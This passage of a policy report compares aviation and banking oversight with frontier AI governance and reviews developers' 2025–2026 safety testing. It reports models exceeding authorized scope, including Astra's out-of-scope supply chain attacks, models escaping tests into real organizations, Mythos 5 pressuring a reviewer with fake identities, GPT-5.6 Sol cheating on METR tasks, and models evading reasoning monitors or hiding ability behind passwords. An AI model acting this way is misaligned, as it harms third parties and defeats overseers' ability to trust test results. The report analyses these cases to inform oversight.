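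The day before the May agreements, news reports said the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a voluntary review instead. It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

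Nothing in this section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create one by law. Unless it does, the NSA's threshold only determines which models qualify for the programme, and a developer may release a covered model without taking part.

Outsiders know little about how the programme works. The government finished its framework by the August 1 deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials prepared to brief them on August 4 (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Five weeks later the administration still had not published the framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants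 access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber test could show attackers what to aim for, and developers could train their models to score well on it. But the FAA's rules were public, so investigators could show that Boeing had put MCAS failures in the wrong class. Nobody outside the government and the participating companies can check the NSA's threshold that way.

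Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement with developers, some of them before release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It has said it has more than 100 technical staff. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, but only some of them work on safety tests, so total staff numbers are a poor guide to which organization has more testers.

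Government testers have less time than the FAA had. Boeing's 737 MAX took five years to certify. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major new AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, and the June order offers testers at most 30 days with each. Testers also mainly see the finished or nearly finished model, while the developer's staff have its training history, internal discussions and records of everyday use.

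### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The supplier must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

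A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It is also supposed to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when it cannot find a suitable one. The code requires the company to assign responsibility for checking that its risk management works, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

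On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the supplier to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a supplier up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

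These are the strongest government powers in the table, and they resemble a bank supervisor's. But an AI company can sell its model without hearing from the Commission, whereas a bank has to wait for its supervisor's approval. The Commission therefore has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act while people are already using the product.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, developers must publish a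 summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outside evaluators seldom examine. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

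Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law. Boeing must likewise follow its procedures manual, but the FAA has to approve that manual, whereas California does not approve frameworks. A developer can therefore comply by setting a very high threshold in its framework and following it. A developer that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

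New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and works in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though each developer would still have been the first to judge its own model. The version the governor negotiated dropped that ban.

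Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Until then, developers in all three states can meet their legal duties largely with their own tests.

Auditing on that scale needs qualified auditors. In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A state can supervise the people who inspect models by checking their credentials, without judging any model itself.

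The federal government may still weaken the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The leading House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to her changes.

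### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking that nobody intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
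- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, penalties, supervising agency or government certification, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they should test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

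The companies accepted some deadlines when they met administration officials on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will "aim to" meet by the later date to review compliance. On this timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor could help shape the standards or just work with whatever the company chooses.

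The accord is the clearest case of self-assessment among the government-backed arrangements. An external auditor is better than a company checking itself, but the company picks the auditor, and the accord does not require the auditor to report its findings to the government. Boeing also picked its unit members, but they were accountable to the FAA for their findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised closer outside scrutiny than the accord requires. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see how it makes decisions as well as how its finished models perform, and they could ask questions while a design can still be changed. They might come to resemble the FAA inspectors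 stationed in Boeing's factories, but without the inspectors' legal authority, because the companies admit them voluntarily.

### The nearest things to delegation

Governments generally do not approve AI services before launch, but China is the main exception. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to assess the services' security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, officials also test each service and can hold up its launch. A 2024 technical standard set out how companies should run their own tests and required at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be acceptable.

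This is closest to the banking arrangement, because the company supplies the results, the state sets the pass mark and officials decide whether to accept the results. It is not delegation in the FAA's sense, since the company does not act for the state. The standard mainly covers forbidden content, discrimination and similar matters, and covers much less of the dangerous abilities that Western developers test for.

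The EU's AI Act will use something like delegation for a few high-risk systems, including some facial recognition systems. Private organizations called notified bodies, which national authorities designate, will certify that these systems meet the rules. The manufacturer pays for the certification but, unlike Boeing with its unit members, does not employ the people who do it. The act has no such procedure for general-purpose models.

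In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power is meant for rare emergencies, and developers would still release most models on their own judgement. Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

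Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026. If it ever required officials to clear each model before release, they would need to judge many technical tests quickly, and would soon have to decide how much of that work to leave to the developers.

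## What AI developers' self-testing found and missed in 2025 and 2026

The results of AI developers' own safety tests have sometimes delayed the developers' products. The tests have also missed flaws, and in 2026 AI models broke into the systems of real organizations during several tests of hacking ability.

In an early case, OpenAI missed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software and websites for its user. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found them in July 2025 while working with OpenAI to look for weaknesses. Under certain conditions, the flaws would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless, but then built an attack that got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and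 UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a success for voluntary testing, which it was, although OpenAI had already released the product when CAISI found the flaws.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher level in its safety framework. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after a few days of testing. On September 1 it confirmed the rating, its first at that level.

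A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and operating system.

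OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It had also paused some training for two weeks and held back larger training runs until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these delays to both the rating and a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test.

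A developer seems to have little reason to exaggerate a result that delays its product, although a Critical rating also advertises the model's capability. Outside tests support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a testing company that works for OpenAI, reported an average success rate of 59 percent for the model on long attack scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided stronger support in December. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, in all 12, Mathur reported in *OpenAI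 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI gave the models a goal but no method, so the test resembles OpenAI's second condition. It was easier than a real attack in several ways, though. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI's caveats include that the network had no human defenders and lacked some standard protections. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, the result suggests that OpenAI's August warning was justified and that the government's testers had underestimated how quickly models would improve.

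### Whether Astra respects limits

Outside tests agreed with OpenAI about what Astra can do, but not about whether it stays within the limits it is given.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and added, as a trap, a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to do what people intend.

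AISI tested Astra before its release and found the opposite ranking. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

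Astra often requested permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Safeguards do not explain the disagreement, because AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking and OpenAI's trap test also ran without active safeguards. Astra's greater skill may explain part of it, because the 29.2 percent figure covers only completed attacks, and a weaker model could have tried and failed. But AISI also reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall. The tests also differed in that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, and this may have pushed the model towards unusual methods.

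AISI acknowledged that Astra may have behaved differently in its tests after noticing signs of a simulation, but still thought similar behaviour was possible outside one. OpenAI's result therefore seems accurate for the temptation OpenAI tested, but it was weak evidence for a general claim about how Astra behaves.

OpenAI published other evidence that weakened its case. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. But Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also reported that when testers told them to, models like Astra could evade the software that monitors their written reasoning, which is one of the protections OpenAI relies on if Astra misbehaves.

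On September 9, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the tests' limitations. The revised card warns that an "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but the first readers saw a less complete warning.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico linked the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would suffice for future models. Withholding a finished flagship model means giving up revenue, so this is some of the best evidence that developers act on their own bad test results.

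### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Some test results depend heavily on how the tester scores them. METR, a non-profit research group, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon is different from how long the model can run.

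When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy, for example by extracting hidden material that reveals the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
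|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given, and beyond the test's reliable range |

The lowest figure may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The highest figure includes work the model did not do. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work.

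Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares 11.3 hours with the result for an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR published three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer that wanted to seem cautious or impressive could pick a different one and report it truthfully. Another tester, AISI, reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

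METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the check was not fully independent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further, stating that the model fell short even of the lower High level, a claim that METR's conclusion supports only in part.

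OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said it understood this review to be a check for confidential information and had changed no conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and told the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour and so would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's better results in OpenAI's tests could therefore mean that it behaves better or that it hides more misbehaviour, and its ability to evade monitoring when instructed to makes hiding harder to rule out. METR argued that outsiders cannot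 settle the question with tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Tests that reached real organizations

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach of its systems before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. OpenAI described the escape on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began checking its past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and the earliest incident dated from April.

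All six incidents took place in tests involving Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models searched for their fictional targets, reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems.

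In every affected run, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once the evidence showed that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models respond better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

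Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support that view, but they cannot fully excuse a model that continued after identifying a real target. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal behaviour.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review. It notified Irregular and the organizations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept those two incidents quiet, so its disclosure is strong evidence of candour. The company said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. Anthropic's own account was the only detailed one available at the time.

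On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had also broken into a real website during a test that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. Developers hire outside testers partly for independence, but one contractor's mistake can affect every developer that uses it.

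AISI had a failure of its own that week. It had given models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

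The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security staff contained the incident within about an hour of an alert on July 28. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It began this test two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. An immediate warning from Anthropic might have led AISI to restrict the models' access, but AISI does not mention receiving one.

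An incident in Australia raises more doubts about how quickly developers report. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files, Help Net Security reported. The break-in reportedly happened in June, and OpenAI is said to have learned of it in August but told the government only in September. If those dates are right, the company went at least a month without knowing what its agent had done, and then did not tell the government promptly.

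### Anthropic's pause pledge

Developers can also change what a test result commits them to. PC Gamer quotes the original September 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted that commitment.

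*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. First, the overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Second, the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

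A decision two weeks earlier illustrates the second reason. Under the old policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

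The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had publicly admitted the difficulty, and it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work even though the policy did not require one. Both facts weigh against the understandable suspicion that Anthropic dropped the lower threshold because its model was approaching it.

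The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund said Anthropic had still given the impression that the pledge was binding and had failed to correct it.

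Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains its decisions to proceed. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was similar.

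Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other developers would weaken their own policies without offering more transparency, and that Anthropic would continue to judge its own progress. They also argued that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

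A later revision, in April, added some outside control by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests in July without any pledge requiring it to, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to pause.

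### Failures that nobody reports

All these cases are public because someone noticed a problem and disclosed it, so they cannot show how many other problems went unnoticed or undisclosed. A developer with no reported incidents may test more carefully than OpenAI and Anthropic, check its records less thoroughly, or not disclose what it finds. Anthropic's April incident, for example, would have looked like a clean test until July.

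The published numbers also don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, where the usual safeguards are on. Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found 10 among 122, or about 1 in 12. The rates differ so much mainly because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose and set a very hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access.

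The disclosures show that developers sometimes publish damaging findings voluntarily, but a company that discloses one incident may still withhold another. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a developer has softened or withheld negative results. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to compare the developer's reports with its complete test records.

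Even complete records would leave out failures that the tests were not designed to provoke. OpenAI's trap test and AISI's simulation both drew on earlier incidents, so they were best at finding behaviour that someone had already seen. According to AISI, searching for failures not seen in any earlier model is an urgent and open problem.

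## Which failures and safeguards carry over to AI oversight

A failure from aviation or banking is likely to recur in AI only if the conditions that caused it are present there too. Safeguards also depend on the conditions that make them work. For example, regulators can test a bank's trading model against its results because there is a new result every trading day.

### Six failures and the conditions behind them

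Regulators miss dangers that nobody tells them about. Key FAA engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and JPMorgan gave its examiners incomplete information about its derivatives. This happens when a firm knows far more than its regulator, gains from silence and controls most of what the regulator sees, all of which are true of AI developers. Government testers can at least run a model themselves, which is how CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but testing a finished model does not show how the company uses an unreleased one. Offices can also fail to share information with each other, as happened inside the FAA. In the United States, CAISI tests models, the NSA sets a classified threshold and a California emergency office receives incident reports, so each could have information the others lack.

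People who make safety findings may have a conflict of interest, because they owe a duty to the public while an employer controls their pay. Many of Boeing's unit members perceived potential undue pressure, and the people who checked risk models at Bear Stearns sat with the traders. AI developers' testers generally make no findings for a government, so they do not yet have the same conflict as Boeing's unit members, but they face commercial pressure without a regulator's authority behind them. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites a press report that OpenAI pushed its safety team to speed through tests to meet a launch date. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord may be closer to the position of Boeing's unit members, because the company will pay them for a judgement that the public is meant to trust.

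An approval can stay in force after the design it covered has changed. Boeing's safety assessment described an earlier, weaker MCAS, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model for a portfolio that kept growing. This can happen when a product changes after its review and nothing forces a new one. AI fits this description more fully than aviation or banking. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change their habits.

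A model can gain abilities even when its developer has not changed it. Salvador gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to reason in steps. This immediately improved the results of capable existing models. Although most AI models have no official approval that could go out of date, their developers' test results and risk reports can.

A measurement can shift when it determines a firm's costs. German banks gave the same company a lower probability of default when the loan was under the internal ratings-based approach, and Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as "major" rather than as a more severe hazard. Firms can shift measurements this way when a result is expensive for them, the method leaves room for judgement and nobody can quickly prove the result wrong. AI thresholds meet these conditions. Crossing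 one can require costly safeguards, and test results can depend heavily on scoring choices, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evidence that AI developers have skewed their results is thin, however. Anthropic dropped a threshold when it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed it, but OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating that delayed the product. The German study was persuasive because it compared estimates for the same company under different rules. A similar check on AI would require many ratings of the same models by testers with different stakes in the result.

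Firms also measure the same risk differently. When the Basel Committee gave banks the same test portfolios, their risk estimates varied widely. Aviation has less of this problem because every manufacturer works with the FAA's permitted failure rates, although some certification plans at Boeing were far more detailed than others. The problem arises when each firm chooses its own method, and frontier AI developers choose their own thresholds as well. When OpenAI and Britain's AISI tested how well the same two models stayed within their limits, they ranked them in opposite order. Officials can therefore learn little from one company's rating about how its model compares with a competitor's.

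Finally, politicians can press a regulator to rely more heavily on firms. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to delegate fully, and American bank regulators decided to rewrite their 2023 proposal after large banks campaigned against it. This pressure builds when politicians consider an industry vital and its regulator slow. They see AI this way too, though governments have mostly declined to take control in the first place. Trump's June 2026 order made government review voluntary, and New York's governor negotiated away a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Competition with China strengthens the case for light regulation. Salvador favours government approval but counts the possible loss of America's lead among the most serious obstacles to it. Some lawmakers are pushing for more control, with compulsory audits in Illinois and talk in the Senate of a power to block unsafe models.

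### What AI lacks

The FAA can let a Boeing engineer make a finding because it has already written the rule the engineer applies. For example, one rule requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. American rules for commercial space launches go further and cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001.

No comparable list exists for frontier AI. Salvador ranks writing a complete list, and then showing that a model satisfies it, among the hardest problems for any approval system. Experts have little experience of serious AI accidents. They may also assume that future accidents will resemble past ones, or overlook two faults that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. Until such a list exists, government could delegate running AI tests but would have few fixed rules for a developer's employees to apply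 on its behalf.

AI developers also have no licence that officials can withdraw without drastic effects. A bank that loses approval for its models can stay open by using the standard risk weights. American and British officials have no approval to take away from AI developers, and if the European Commission made a developer withdraw a model, customers would have no standard version to use instead.

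Another difference is that AI models may recognize tests. Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. According to Salvador, the company deceived regulators until August 2015, when an employee defied supervisors and told the regulators. An AI model could behave better under test without its developer planning it. A developer could also cheat deliberately, because researchers have shown that a model can be trained to imitate a weaker one until it receives a password.

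### What 10,000 loans can show

Aviation and banking also have long records of accidents and losses against which to check a forecast. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans and reports a PD of 0.5 percent. It should see about 50 defaults in a year:

10,000 × 0.5% = 50

If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 7, so 100 defaults in a year would be about seven standard deviations above the forecast. The probability of that is less than one in a billion if the PD is right, so the supervisor could safely conclude that the model was wrong.

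Real borrowers share an economy, so their defaults are correlated and the evidence is weaker. Under the Basel II mortgage formula, with its correlation of 0.15, a pool with a true PD of 0.5 percent reaches a default rate of 1 percent whenever the economy is at least 1.11 standard deviations worse than average:

(−2.576 + 0.387 × 1.11) / 0.922 ≈ −2.33

N(−2.33) ≈ 1%

probability of such a year: 1 − N(1.11) ≈ 13%

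A single year with 100 defaults would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the model was bad. The supervisor could wait for more years of data or check whether other banks with similar loans also had twice as many defaults as they expected.

An AI developer that tests for a catastrophe usually hopes to see no events at all. Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. The highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies:

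(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. If the model then performed a million similar tasks a day (an invented figure), it could fail up to 300 times a day. The developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million.

Those trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each with 100 small variations, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which puts the limit near 3 percent. If the model behaves well because it recognizes the tests, no number of tests can establish a limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

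Aviation has the same difficulty with its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, since nobody flies a new design for 3 billion hours before it is certified. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts. This method can go wrong, as Boeing's calculations for MCAS showed, but there is no equally established way to break an AI model into parts and measure them. Salvador mentions a proposal to assign a probability to each step in an argument that a model is safe and then combine them, though the probabilities would still be largely expert judgement.

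For common misbehaviour, however, AI developers have better data than banks or aircraft makers. They can rerun the same model thousands of times in a few days, whereas a bank has to wait a year for new data on mortgage defaults. OpenAI's simulation of Astra at work was large enough to produce dozens of serious flags.

### Seven safeguards and what they would cost

A duty to report changes would suit AI well. Developers would notify officials when they retrained a model, connected it to new tools, removed a safeguard or started using it more widely inside the company. Salvador proposes that developers give notice before fine-tuning a released model (training it further to adjust its behaviour), then repeat a sample of its tests while customers continue to use it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when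 an assumption no longer holds.

In aviation, the manufacturer decides which changes are material, which is a weakness. Using a fixed list of events or a jump in a test score to trigger retesting would leave AI developers less room for judgement. The main drawback is the repeated testing. Gomez and colleagues rate internal audits of models as more expensive and disruptive than audits of the surrounding systems or governance, because model audits need scarce specialists and can delay a release.

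Reserving novel features for government review would be harder to transfer to AI. The FAA adds "special conditions" when its rules don't cover a new feature, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador imagines a model that proves able to navigate the internet during training. Officials might then require it to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors. But officials have to recognize what is new, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS. So much of a frontier model may also be new that nearly all of it would qualify for government review.

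Such reviews also need expert staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Salvador cites a 2020 estimate that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government. But he expects few frontier models to need review at one time, so a small staff might be enough.

Parallel testing should work better for AI than it did at Boeing, because AI testers can work on identical copies of a model. The FAA and Boeing inspected different aircraft in alternating weeks, so one group might have had the easier ones. Salvador suggests that officials repeat a sample of the developer's tests without revealing which ones, and add their own private tests. AISI's work on Astra has already shown the benefit, since it contradicted OpenAI's reassuring result.

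The government would have to pay for computing power, protect a copy of the model from thieves, and contain the tests better than AISI and the developers did in July 2026. It would also have to make sure the developer released the same model that officials had tested. Salvador considers secretly substituting a different model one of the hardest kinds of evasion to prevent.

An AI equivalent of the leverage ratio or the output floor would require minimum protections, such as strong security against theft and monitoring of internal use, for every large model regardless of its test results. The burden would fall most heavily on developers whose models really were safe.

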